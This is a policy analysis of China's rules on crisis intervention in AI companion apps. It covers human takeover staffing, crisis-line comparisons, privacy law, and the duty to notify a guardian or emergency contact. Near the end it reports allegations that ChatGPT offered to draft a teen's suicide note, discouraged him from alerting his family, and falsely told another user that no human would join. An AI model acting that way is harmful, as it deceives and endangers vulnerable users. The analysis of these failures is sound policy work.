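The 33 minutes is the average length of the calls in the Hangzhou hotline study. Typing is slower than talking, so a written conversation could well take longer, though an experienced operator might be able to handle two at once. The number of users at risk is by far the largest uncertainty, and the rate on companion apps may be higher than the ChatGPT rate used here. But OpenAI counted people who showed explicit signs of *possible* planning or intent, and the draft's trigger was a clear statement, so some of those people would not have qualified for a takeover. Users who intended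 self-harm but not suicide would add to the total.

The estimate also assumes that staff make no mistakes when they check users' messages. If they wrongly dismissed 5% of the users at risk, about 68 people a week would be left talking to the AI.

Sixty-five is also too low because it leaves no slack. If each person worked 30 hours a week, fewer than 12 would be on duty at any moment, and the average workload would keep all of them busy. When several alerts arrived together, users would wait, and the staff would never have a quiet hour to catch up. Call centres plan for this with Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that estimates how many callers will have to wait. If alerts arrived at random but at the same average rate all day, 11 people checking alerts and another 11 holding conversations would let about 95% of users through each stage without a wait. Filling those 22 places day and night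 would take about 123 people, and more if alerts peaked late at night.

A small app with 10,000 weekly users would have about 113 alerts a week and two users at risk a day, which is less than one person's work. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes six employees, who would be idle most of the time. Small companies would do better to share a service, though the draft's limits on passing data to third parties would have made that difficult.

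### Comparison with real services

Crisis services show that people can handle this volume of conversation, though usually not within one company. The weekly averages below are calculated from the totals each service reports.

| Service | What it counts | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative app, a million weekly users | Alerts | 11,335 |
| Illustrative app | Users at risk, flagged | 1,350 |
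| 988 Lifeline, United States | Texts and chats since 2022 | about 34,000 |
| Crisis Text Line, United States | Contacts in 2025 | about 29,000 |
| Boys Town, United States | Contacts involving suicidal ideation, January–July 2026 | about 410 |
| A 24-hour Chinese hotline | Calls since 2007 | about 390 |
| MIELI crisis chat, Finland | Attempts to start a chat in 2025 | about 210 |

Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) counts more than 23 million contacts with the US national crisis line in its first four years, including 4 million texts and 3 million chats. The illustrative app would produce alerts at a third of the rate at which 988 receives texts and chats from the whole country. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports more than 1.5 million contacts in 2025. A conversation for every alert therefore seems unrealistic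 for all but the largest companies. The 1,350 users at risk are more manageable, but they are still more than three times the number of people with suicidal ideation who contact Boys Town.

黄 (2026) reports in *这条24小时服务的热线，接住了那些最绝望的时刻* that the Chinese hotline's operators have answered 388,000 calls since it opened in October 2007, 64,000 of them high-risk. That is about 64 high-risk calls a week. An app with a million users would have to deal with about 20 times as many people.

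In Finland, demand for crisis chat exceeds the staff available to answer it. MIELI ry, a mental health association, received 10,853 attempts to start a conversation on its crisis chat in 2025 and answered 4,954 of them, or 46%, a record and up from 35% the year before. The association had fewer attempts in the year than the illustrative app has alerts in a week. A user who finds a crisis chat busy at least learns that quickly. If an app promised that a person was coming and nobody came, the user might wait instead of calling someone else.

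Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, cites an estimate that AI social apps in China had 70.3 million active users in November 2025. If all of them used the apps every week, the ratio of 65 staff per million would mean nearly 4,600 staff nationwide, before allowing for queues. China could train that many. It is fair to ask whether they should work for chatbot companies or for hotlines that anyone can call, but the draft avoided that question by charging the cost to the companies.

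### Why a person at all?

Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, gives one of the clearest defences of human takeover. Sofi reads the draft as resting on the idea that a company offering emotional AI to millions of people has to employ staff for the crisis work that follows, "rather than automate it away". Sofi also argues that companion chatbots are badly suited to a crisis because they have been validating and agreeing with the user all along, which makes it hard for them to start contradicting the user. Crisis intervention calls for someone who will take the lead, challenge distorted thinking and tell the person plainly not to act on it.

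A takeover could also spare the user from starting again elsewhere. In an interview in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* (Hepburn), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous sums up the usual chatbot response to someone in crisis as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". A person who joins the chat doesn't send the user away, and can ask what is stopping them from calling a friend. Chatbots in the September 2026 tests almost never asked this.

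The argument from human judgment is weaker than it sounds, though. Software matched or beat the Hangzhou operators on some judgments, and the Chinese models in the 2026 tests kept asking about the user's safety, which a tired moderator might not do. A careful company could also instruct a model to ask what is stopping the user. If better replies were the only benefit of human takeover, the case for it would weaken every year.

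Unlike an automated system, a person can take responsibility and get other people to act. Police who received thousands of automated alerts, seven in eight of them false, would soon stop treating them as urgent. They are more likely to respond to someone who has spent twenty minutes with the user and can explain why they are worried. If the user dies, a regulator or the family can examine that person's decision, whereas a company that relied on an automated system can blame a threshold nobody remembers choosing.

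Human takeover makes each crisis expensive for the provider, which gives it a reason to design characters that don't deepen users' despair. The expense also gives the provider a reason to set its detector to flag fewer people, so a regulator would have to check the detector as well as the staff.

### Would a stranger make things worse?

The most serious objection to having a person take over comes from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, who warns that a stranger suddenly joining the conversation could make the crisis worse. Singer and Sheehan, who report his warning, still call the instinct towards human intervention understandable.

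A takeover might itself harm the user. People tell a chatbot things they haven't told anyone, partly because nobody is there. When a stranger writes, "Hello, I'm from the safety team", the user learns that somebody has been reading the conversation, perhaps including the romantic or sexual parts. They may feel ashamed and close the app when they are most in danger. If they survive, they may not say such things to the app again. A Chinese volunteer project provides some support for this last point. In *Technology as a force for good?*, Pufpaff writes that calling in the authorities can make people at risk more reclusive, which makes later warnings harder to detect.

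A provider could reduce the surprise by telling users when they register that a person may join the conversation if a user's life seems to be in danger. Few people read such notices, so it would help to repeat the notice when the conversation turns to suicide. However, some users would then hide their intentions from the start. No figures are available on how many would do so, but it could easily be a large share of those drawn to the app by its privacy.

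It seems better for the chatbot to ask first. It could explain that a trained person is available and ask whether the user would like to talk to them in the same window. Many users would refuse, as people often refuse referrals, but the AI conversation would stay open, and the staff member could use that time to check the user's record and prepare to call for help. The draft did not allow for this because it required the person to take over whether or not the user agreed, which is a good reason not to regret that the CAC dropped that exact wording.

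A provider should not try to avoid the shock by having a staff member type as the virtual partner without telling the user. The notice that the user is talking to an AI would then be false, and a user who found out would have reason to distrust every later offer of help.

Daum's objection also has to be weighed against the alternatives. Both versions of the rules require the provider to contact someone the user knows, and many people would feel more exposed by a call to their mother than by a stranger in the chat. A trained person might even let the user choose who hears about it and how. The objection is therefore strong against an unannounced takeover but much weaker when the user is offered one. Nobody appears to have tested either approach with users of a companion chatbot. A provider could do so fairly safely by randomly varying how it introduces the staff member and comparing how many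 users stay in the conversation.

False alarms add to the problem. Without a check, a stranger would join the conversations of 9,985 people a week who were not at risk, including some who were writing a tragic scene. Sofi concedes that emergency outreach to someone who was only exaggerating can itself do harm. A check prevents most of this, but it relies on staff reading messages without the user noticing, which is still an intrusion.

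### Staff who burn out, aren't trained or want to leave

If 65 people shared the work evenly, each would check about 174 alerts and hold about 21 conversations with users at risk every week, or around a thousand conversations a year. At the Boys Town ratio, 1,350 users would mean about 22 attempts in progress a week, so each employee would deal with one every three weeks, and some of those users would die. Few people could do this for long without supervision, time off after bad shifts and the option of moving to other work, all of which would require more staff. Crisis Text Line spreads the burden among many volunteers, but a company selling companion chatbots would be unlikely to find people willing to do this work for free.

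Training is the other obvious weakness. The draft would have allowed a content moderator with a script to replace a model that had at least been trained to check on the user's safety. An untrained person might argue with the user, promise secrecy and then break it, or panic. The obvious answer is to employ better people, and a technical standard could set a minimum number of training hours and require a specialist on call. Until such a standard exists, a rule requiring a human takeover does very little to guarantee that the user gets competent help.

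Companies also have reasons to keep these conversations short. If the average conversation took 15 minutes longer, the illustrative provider would need 11 more employees. A court or regulator could also later criticise any extra message. The cheapest way to take over is for a person to paste a hotline number, wish the user well and close the window, which would not have breached the draft. Article 23 of the draft strengthened the incentive to keep conversations short, because a nervous company could read it as a reason to cut off someone in despair.

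A rule against staff leaving too early would help. It might require them to stay until the user is with somebody, has reached another service or has chosen to stop. The regulator could also ask for the median length of takeovers and the share that staff ended. The monthly report on Spain's 024 crisis line, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Informe mensual mayo 2026 Línea 024* (2026), already has separate sections for calls and online chats that staff passed to the emergency number, 112. Chinese providers could similarly report on takeovers that staff passed to emergency services.

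### Does human support save lives?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the United States. Shastri (2026), in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years of new 988*, reports on a study that found nearly 4,400 fewer suicide deaths among teenagers and young adults in the first two and a half years of the 988 number than projected from earlier trends. Researchers can't randomly refuse to answer suicidal callers, so comparisons of this kind are often the best available. But something else may have reduced deaths in the same years. An older ten-digit line existed before 2022, so the study compares a better-funded line and an easier number with the earlier service, rather than human support with none.

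The result only partly applies to companion chatbots. It supports the belief that talking to a trained person can help, but people who call 988 have decided to talk to someone, while a takeover reaches people who had chosen to talk to a machine. Those users may be harder to help, or they may be the people hotlines miss.

China's "tree hole" project is closer on this point, because its volunteers also approach people who haven't asked for them. A tree hole (树洞) is an online place where people leave secrets, often in the comments under an old post on the microblogging site Weibo. *Characteristics of High Suicide Risk Messages From Users of a Social Network* explains that the project looks there because people at risk of suicide usually do not actively seek help. The project's own 2021 paper, *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology*, adds that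 stigma keeps them from telling family, friends or professionals, and that Weibo has become the main social media channel where they express suicidal thoughts and look for support.

Huang Zhisheng, an AI professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, started the project. Its software gives each comment a risk level from 1 to 10 and reports those at level 6 or above. According to 2019 figures that Pufpaff quotes, the software usually found six to ten a day, and 82% of the flagged comments were about suicide plans. About 220 members, including psychiatrists, were spread across China and Europe, so somebody was always awake. They usually began with a private message. If the danger seemed imminent, they contacted the authorities.

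The volunteers' workload was tiny compared with the roughly 1,600 alerts a day that the illustrative app would produce. Their software could reach 82%, against the app's 12%, without being better, because it searched places where people go to write about despair. A far larger share of the messages there concerned real danger than in a companion app, which has to search everyone's small talk.

One case shows both the value of human involvement and its risks. The software flagged a woman who had written that she planned to kill herself after her birthday. Zhou Zihan, a psychological consultant in Shanghai who volunteered for the project, watched her account and informed the police when the woman resigned from her job the day after her birthday. Zhou had asked them to check on the woman without disturbing her, but they told all her former colleagues about her depression. Zhou later spoke to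 a local officer about how to approach someone at risk. The next time the software flagged the woman, the police sent a female staff member to talk to her, and according to Zhou, the woman decided not to kill herself.

One intervention harmed the woman and another seems to have helped her, and the difference was in how people behaved after the alert. A Chinese provider that calls the police will often depend on officers it has never trained, so it would be worth agreeing beforehand on what they may reveal and to whom.

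The number of lives the project has saved is much less certain. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*, a research review, credits it with preventing 3,629 "potential suicides", citing a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues that the review classes as qualitative. Most people who write about suicide do not go on to die by it, and a study without a comparison group can't show how many of the 3,629 would have, so the figure is better read as a count of interventions. It suggests that a good number of people will answer a stranger's message about their suicidal thoughts, which counts somewhat against Daum's fear.

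However, the tree hole users had posted publicly. Pufpaff still asks whether a public post amounts to consent to being contacted, and that question is much harder for a private chat with a virtual partner. In other respects, a provider is better placed than the volunteers, who know only what a user has made public or told them directly. A provider has the whole conversation and, under the final Measures, usually an emergency contact. Huang drew the same distinction between the volunteers and Facebook, which already holds its users' private information. Facebook's software flags suicidal posts and prompts the users who wrote them to contact friends or support services, and the company contacts the authorities when the danger seems imminent.

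The best comparison would be an intervention team at a large Chinese platform, working with private messages and real names under Chinese law. No platform appears to have published an evaluation of such a team or reported how a takeover in a companion app went. The most useful figure would be how many users keep talking once they know a person has joined, and it would also be one of the easiest to collect.

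## When should a guardian or emergency contact be told?

A Chinese provider must tell someone the user knows once the user clearly expresses an intention to die or to self-harm, though it may choose whether to have a human join the chat. Article 13 does not explain how to notify that person, and no provision lets an adult opt out. OpenAI and Meta run comparable systems outside China, most of them voluntary, and have published enough about them to show what notifying someone involves.

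### From a name on a form to a message

An emergency contact is useful only if the number works and the person is willing to help, but Article 12 doesn't require providers to check either. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a simple check used in an optional feature for adults. The user names one adult, who receives an explanation of the role and has a week to accept. If that person declines or doesn't reply, OpenAI tells the user to choose someone else. A Chinese provider could do the same by text message and repeat the check every year or so, because people change numbers and couples separate.

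Guardians are harder to verify. An identity check shows who registered, but not who that person's parents are, and Just Security points out that children can register with an adult's details. Suppose a 13-year-old boy opens an account with his mother's identity number and gives his father as the contact. If the boy writes that he wants to die, the provider will call the father and tell him that his wife is in danger. Staff should ask early in the call whether anyone else in the family uses the account.

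The provider then has to decide whether the user has crossed the threshold. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) sets a low threshold for teenagers who use its assistant, Meta AI. A clear reference to hurting oneself counts even if it is subtle. People review every chat that the software flags, and if they can't tell what the teenager meant, Meta alerts the parent anyway. That seems reasonable when the contact is a parent, who can gently ask the teenager about it, but it would be much less reasonable for a 35-year-old whose emergency contact is a colleague.

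The Measures don't require anyone to review an alert before the provider makes contact, but without that check false alarms would frighten many families.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The warning is useful because it gives users a chance to call the contact themselves, which is probably the best outcome available, but it also gives someone who doesn't want help time to close the app. An hour is also a long time to wait when a user has said they will kill themselves that night.

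The notice should be brief. OpenAI's sample gives the user's name, states that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out to them. It includes no part of the chat. A companion app's name alone can disclose a secret. Many users would mind their mother learning about a virtual boyfriend, though few would be embarrassed if she learned that they used ChatGPT. The provider could give the company's name instead of the app's, and it should never describe the character.

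However, a call that gives too little information sounds like a fraud. A stranger ringing at night to say that your daughter is in trouble sounds like a familiar scam. This is a good reason to have contacts accept the role in advance, since they would then know which company might call and could check the number.

### If nobody answers

A text message might count as contacting a parent, but a sleeping parent won't see it until morning. If a user is in immediate danger, the provider should call as well as text, and keep the user talking in the meantime. Asking for two contacts at registration would also help. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who can't reach the user to try another channel, then another person who could check on them, and to call the emergency services if the danger may be immediate. It also states that the contact is not responsible for keeping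 the user safe, and a Chinese provider should tell contacts the same.

The Measures do not expressly require a provider to call the police or an ambulance. But the duty to take "necessary" intervention measures continues if nobody answers the phone, so a regulator could fault a provider that called once and then stopped.

OpenAI's position on contacting emergency services has shifted, at least for teenagers. In August 2025 it said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal ideation, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Introducing parental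 controls* (2025) that it was still preparing its process for reaching emergency services. Just Security reported in 2026 that alerts about young users in acute distress may go to law enforcement in rare cases.

There is less sign of change for adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes notifying the police about imminent and credible risks to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, alerts to parents, and the trusted contact feature, which was then about to launch.

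Meta is going further by building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or a teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. It has not said how many of those people were in danger or what happened when help arrived, so the figure shows little more than that the practice is feasible on a large scale.

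### What Chinese privacy law allows

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a company handle personal data only on one of the grounds listed in its Article 13. A statement of suicidal intent is almost certainly "sensitive" data, which the law defines as information, such as health data, whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. A company that relies on consent to handle sensitive data needs separate consent (单独同意), meaning the user agrees to that particular use and not just to a long set of terms.

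Consent is a poor basis for the call itself, because users can withdraw it, and those who object most strongly are the most likely to do so. But the law expressly allows providers to handle personal information without consent when this is necessary to protect someone's life or health in an emergency. It also allows handling that is necessary to fulfil a legal obligation. The table matches these grounds to what a provider has to do.

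| Step | Most plausible ground | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scan users' messages for danger | Separate consent, or legal obligation | Most users are in no emergency |
| Keep the contact's name and number | The contact's consent, or legal obligation | The user supplies the data, not the contact |
| Tell the contact about the danger | Emergency protection of life or health | Telling them must be necessary |

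The emergency ground covers the call far better than the months of scanning that precede it. A provider could argue that the Measures oblige it to scan, since it can't otherwise identify users at risk. But the Measures are only a departmental rule, and lawyers can dispute whether such a rule creates a "statutory" obligation (法定义务) under the privacy law. A cautious provider would ask at registration for separate consent to the scanning and rely on the emergency ground for the call.

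If a provider relies on the privacy law's emergency ground to contact a guardian or emergency contact, it may delay informing the user when there is no time to do so, but it must inform the user once the emergency is over. It must also assess the effects on privacy before it starts handling sensitive data in this way, and keep the assessment for at least three years.

The Measures' general duty to protect privacy also applies to the call. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 16 keeps the draft's ban on giving users' interaction data to third parties without express consent, unless the law provides otherwise. An emergency contact is a third party, so the safest course, which OpenAI also follows, is to tell the contact about the danger without quoting or forwarding any messages.

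The contact has privacy rights too. A woman may not know that her former husband has given her number to a virtual-girlfriend app. In countries that require a legal basis for handling a contact's details, OpenAI cites its "legitimate interests" in safety, a ground found in European law. The Chinese statute has no equivalent. Asking contacts to accept the role would solve this, because they would learn what the company holds and could agree or refuse.

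### The adult who objects

If the 35-year-old with a virtual partner writes that he will kill himself tonight and that nobody is to call his sister, the provider still has to contact someone, because neither Article 13 nor the emergency ground makes an exception for his objection. Staff can, however, ask what worries him about the call and whether he would prefer them to ring a friend. If he names one, contacting that friend should satisfy the rule, since he has in effect changed his emergency contact.

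Chinese professionals who treat suicidal people face a similar conflict. The Mental Health Law requires counsellors to respect their clients' privacy and keep their secrets. The Chinese Psychological Society's 2018 ethics code makes an exception when a client is in serious danger of harming themselves or others, and makes the psychologist responsible for warning the client's legal guardian, an identifiable potential victim or the relevant authorities. Good clinicians explain this limit at the first session, try to get the client's agreement before contacting anyone, and disclose no more than the listener needs to know. A chatbot company can adopt these practices, but it can't so easily gain the knowledge of the client that makes a clinician's judgment about danger trustworthy.

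The code is less helpful for adults like the man above, because a mentally competent adult has no guardian to warn, and his emergency contact is just someone he named on a form.

The call may give relatives power over whether the user is hospitalized, as well as information. Under the Mental Health Law, if a person with a severe mental disorder has harmed themselves or is in danger of doing so, a hospital admits them if their guardian consents, even against their wishes. If the guardian refuses, the hospital may not admit them on that ground. For some users, admission will begin treatment they needed, while others will see it as what they feared when they chose to confide in a machine.

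### The guardian who is the danger

If a 15-year-old writes that she is going to kill herself because her father beats her, Article 13, applied mechanically, would require the provider to call him, perhaps within minutes, and tell him that she has been talking. He might take her phone away or do something worse.

The provider may be able to comply without contacting the father, because the text requires contact with the guardian *or* the emergency contact. It could call the girl's aunt if it has her number, or the other parent if the girl says that this is safe. The Law on the Protection of Minors also requires organisations in close contact with children to report suspected abuse at once to the police, civil affairs or education authorities. It is debatable whether an app is in "close contact" with its users, but any organisation may report. The provider should call the police, explain that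 a parent is the suspected abuser, and not contact him. If the father is the only contact on file, the provider would do better to break the letter of Article 13 than to follow it, and a regulator who punished it for that would be making a serious mistake.

The technical standard should include this exception. Without it, a night-shift employee with a checklist will probably ring the first number on the screen.

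Parental controls for teenagers show how hard it is to protect children from strangers and from their parents at the same time. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a teenager can unlink their account from a parent's at any time, but that the parent is then notified. The notice reassures ordinary parents, but a child with a violent parent may decide it is safer to keep the link and stop writing about what happens at home.

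### Do calls to relatives help, or do they silence people?

Unlike a chatbot or a distant counsellor, a relative can go to the user, stay the night, put dangerous things out of reach and take the user to hospital.

Some of the best evidence that chosen supporters matter comes from an American trial with 448 adolescents hospitalized for suicide risk. Half received the usual treatment. The other half also named adults they trusted, and the researchers taught those adults how to help and telephoned them weekly for three months. King and colleagues reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2019 that, 11 to 14 years later, 13 of the 225 in usual treatment had died, compared with 2 of the 223 whose chosen adults had received support. These figures are small and include deaths from all causes, so the true effect could be much smaller than they suggest. The adults in the trial had also agreed to help and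 learned how, whereas an emergency contact in China may get a call from an unknown number without any preparation.

The opposing worry is that people who expect disclosure will stop confiding. Ford and colleagues tested this in a 1997 experiment published in *JAMA*, in which 562 Californian high-school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment where the doctor either promised confidentiality or didn't mention it. The promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive matters, including their mental health, from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. Some students heard a promise with limits, which is the closest to what a Chinese companion app can honestly offer. Of those students, 62% said they would return, compared with 72% of those who heard a promise of complete confidentiality.

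Adults hide suicidal thoughts for similar reasons. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent cited fear of practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were reduced or controlled. The study included only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is.

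The disagreement depends on how many users would keep quiet if chatbots called their contacts, and on how much the calls would help the rest. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 users would tell a chatbot that they meant to die, and its reply alone would lead 20 of them to safety. If calls to contacts made 14% of the users keep quiet, as the drop from 72% to 62% would suggest, 86 would still speak up. The calls would then do more good than harm if they raised the share of those 86 who reached safety from 20% to a little over 23%. If half the users kept quiet, that share would have to double to 40%.

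The first of those targets looks easy to reach and the second looks very hard, so the size of the silencing effect matters a lot. The students' figure may be too low for companion apps, because they were imagining an ordinary visit to a doctor, while many people choose a virtual partner because it will never tell anyone. But a user in despair may not be thinking about the terms of service, which would make the effect smaller.

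Chinese providers could test whether asking users for an emergency contact changes how often they mention suicide. Some users opened accounts before 15 July 2026 without naming a contact, while others had to name one when they joined. A provider could ask a random selection of the earlier users for a contact before asking the rest, and compare how often the two groups mention suicide over the following months. The study would need an ethics review, and someone outside the company should check the results. No provider appears to have run such a study.

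### Compulsory contacts and voluntary ones

The foreign systems let users decide whether to take part, which reduces the risk of silencing people. The table compares these systems with the final Measures.

| System | Who is covered | Who hears | Person reviews first? | Emergency services for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Measures | All users of human-like interactive services | Guardian or emergency contact | Not required | Not expressly required |
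| OpenAI, adults | Those who name a contact who accepts | The chosen adult | Yes | Not referring cases as of August 2025 |
| OpenAI, teenagers | Those linked to a parent | The parent | Yes | In rare cases, according to Just Security |
| Meta AI, teenagers | Those whose parents use Instagram supervision | The parent | Yes | In preparation, for adults as well |

If naming a contact is optional, fewer users will have one. If one in twenty of the 1,500 at-risk users in the earlier illustration had set up a contact, the company could notify somebody about 75 of them. With a compulsory field on the registration form, it could do so for far more, even if a third of the numbers were useless.

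OpenAI has not said publicly how many people have a trusted contact. A company spokesperson told a reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) only that there had been "good adoption". The reporter had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature, and neither had several other users. When a colleague opened a new account, the set-up process didn't mention it, and the voice version at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing in distress.

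Once an emergency has begun, it is late to ask a user to name a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to choose somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. That belief may make them the least likely to name anyone.

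These comments support the Chinese decision to ask for a contact at registration, but not to ask with just a blank form field. A clinician helps a patient think about who would respond well. An app could at least explain what the contact is for and suggest choosing someone the user could be honest with.

Companion apps outside China seem to have much weaker arrangements than the general assistants do. In March 2025 Character.AI launched a tool that shows parents how their teenagers use the app, but, according to Axios, the teenager has to sign up and enter the parent's email address. ConductAtlas, a tracker of company policies, quotes a Character.AI safety page that describes the same arrangement. A teenager who is hiding despair from their parents is unlikely to do so. When a user states an intent to self-harm, Chai, another companion app, shows a notification that refers them to crisis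 services, according to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*.

Families also have to opt in to supervision on Instagram. When Instagram announced alerts about repeated searches for suicide-related terms, PBS News' *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* (2026) noted that only parents enrolled in the supervision programme would receive them.

Once a company can alert parents, it tends to find more reasons to do so. OpenAI's alerts began with self-harm and now also cover signs of disordered eating. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Each addition is defensible, but each makes the chatbot feel a little less private. For adults, OpenAI seems to have narrowed its alerts. Its announcement in May covered talk of self-harm, but its current help page mentions only suicide. In China,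 a 30-year-old who says they intend to self-harm but doesn't want to die triggers the same call as someone planning suicide. For many such adults, a call to their parents would be disproportionate, and a future standard could let providers offer help first.

### Should users with a mental illness have to name a contact?

董 and 汪 propose that the Measures take account of users' mental condition as well as their age. Users with an intellectual disability or mental health problems, like minors and the elderly, would have to give a guardian or emergency contact when they register. Providers would also guide users with these conditions to choose a "service contact" (服务联系人), and would need that person's consent before offering the user emotional companionship.

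Article 12 already appears to require a contact from users in general, so the first addition would change little, but the second would change a lot. 董 and 汪 describe the contact as someone who receives warnings and helps with decisions, and insist that the arrangement must not restrict access to the service. But if the provider needs the contact's consent, a contact who refuses can block the user's access. A woman with depression who has a job and manages her own money would need her brother's approval to talk to a chatbot, while a more severely ill colleague who had never seen a doctor would not.

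Providers would assess whether users belong in the group before letting them open the most immersive features, such as a customised romantic partner. The assessment could include a standard questionnaire and signs in the user's behaviour, and users could voluntarily submit a medical report. The provider would repeat the assessment when a user's behaviour changed markedly. It could then limit the user's time, restrict features or, for users at high risk with nobody to look after them, suspend the features.

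To limit stigma, 董 and 汪 would forbid companies to use the results for advertising profiles or pricing, or in ways that label or discriminate against people. They would also let users challenge a result and have a person review it. When a professional assessment and the app's own test disagree, they recommend that the provider take the more cautious view. This would often let a questionnaire override a psychiatrist's assessment, so someone with a letter confirming their recovery might still have to appeal to get an ordinary account.

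The bigger weakness is that people can avoid the label by lying. If admitting to depression means a relative must approve the account, many users will tick "no", and the provider will know less about them than before. Dropping the consent requirement would remove much of the incentive to lie. The provider could ask every user whether there is anything it should know if they are ever in crisis and who they would want it to call, and make answering optional. A person with bipolar disorder might name the friend who recognised their last episode and add that their parents make things worse.

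## Would these duties have applied in the chatbot-harm cases brought elsewhere?

Several families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over a relative's death, and their court papers describe in unusual detail what the users wrote and how the chatbots replied. The Chinese rules did not bind the companies, because the deaths happened outside China. But the cases can be used to test what the draft and the final Measures would have required of a Chinese provider running the same service for users in mainland China.

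The answers depend on allegations, since none of the cases below appears to have reached a verdict. A complaint is one side's account, and lawyers naturally choose the most damaging messages. The Verge's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI argued the chats quoted in one complaint "require more context" and gave the court more of them under seal.

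Character.AI, which exists for talking to characters, would clearly fall under both the draft and the final Measures. ChatGPT would probably have fallen under the draft's wide definition, but the final Measures cover a general assistant only if there is continuous emotional interaction. Heavy use of ChatGPT could easily show three of the four signs that 董 and 汪 propose, though companionship is not its main purpose. The test below assumes that the rules covered every conversation, which favours the rules.

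### Repeated statements to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant within months. They also allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

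The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let others see. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to.

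The next table applies both Chinese texts to three points in the complaint.

| When | What he disclosed, according to the complaint | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late autumn 2024 | It was calming to know that he could end his life | Preset reply | Soothing words, if the provider saw an extreme emotion |
| Around March 2025 | Photographs of injuries from suicide attempts | Human takeover and contact, as "another extreme situation" | Intervention and contact |
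| Five days before his death | He did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong | Human takeover and contact | Intervention and contact |

A provider that followed either text would therefore have tried to reach Raine's parents or another contact weeks before he died. The provider would have struggled to argue that it hadn't found the danger. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine, and that ChatGPT itself mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

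OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which required him to have a parent's permission and prohibited him from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

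The hundred referrals might help OpenAI in California, but they would hurt a Chinese provider. Although they would largely meet the duty to encourage a user to seek help, they would also show that the provider had repeatedly recognised danger, and it would then have to explain why nobody had called his parents. The argument about terms of use would not help it much either, since neither version of the crisis article makes an exception for users who break the provider's rules.

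The complaint's criticism of a May 2024 rule change is less convincing. It alleges that OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. A flat refusal isn't obviously safer, because it may make a suicidal user feel abandoned. If the allegations are true, the worse failure is that the conversation continued for months without anyone else learning about it. The Chinese duty to contact someone addresses this directly.

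Zane Shamblin died in July 2025 at 23. The McGuireWoods law firm newsletter *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises his parents' claim that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to the GPT-4o model. In November 2025, CNN reviewed the chat logs and reported that he repeatedly told the chatbot of his plan during an overnight conversation of more than four hours. The chatbot was affirming for most of that time and sent a hotline number only near the end.

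The logs also contained a message that a human was taking over the conversation. When Shamblin asked whether this was possible, the chatbot replied that it wasn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy.

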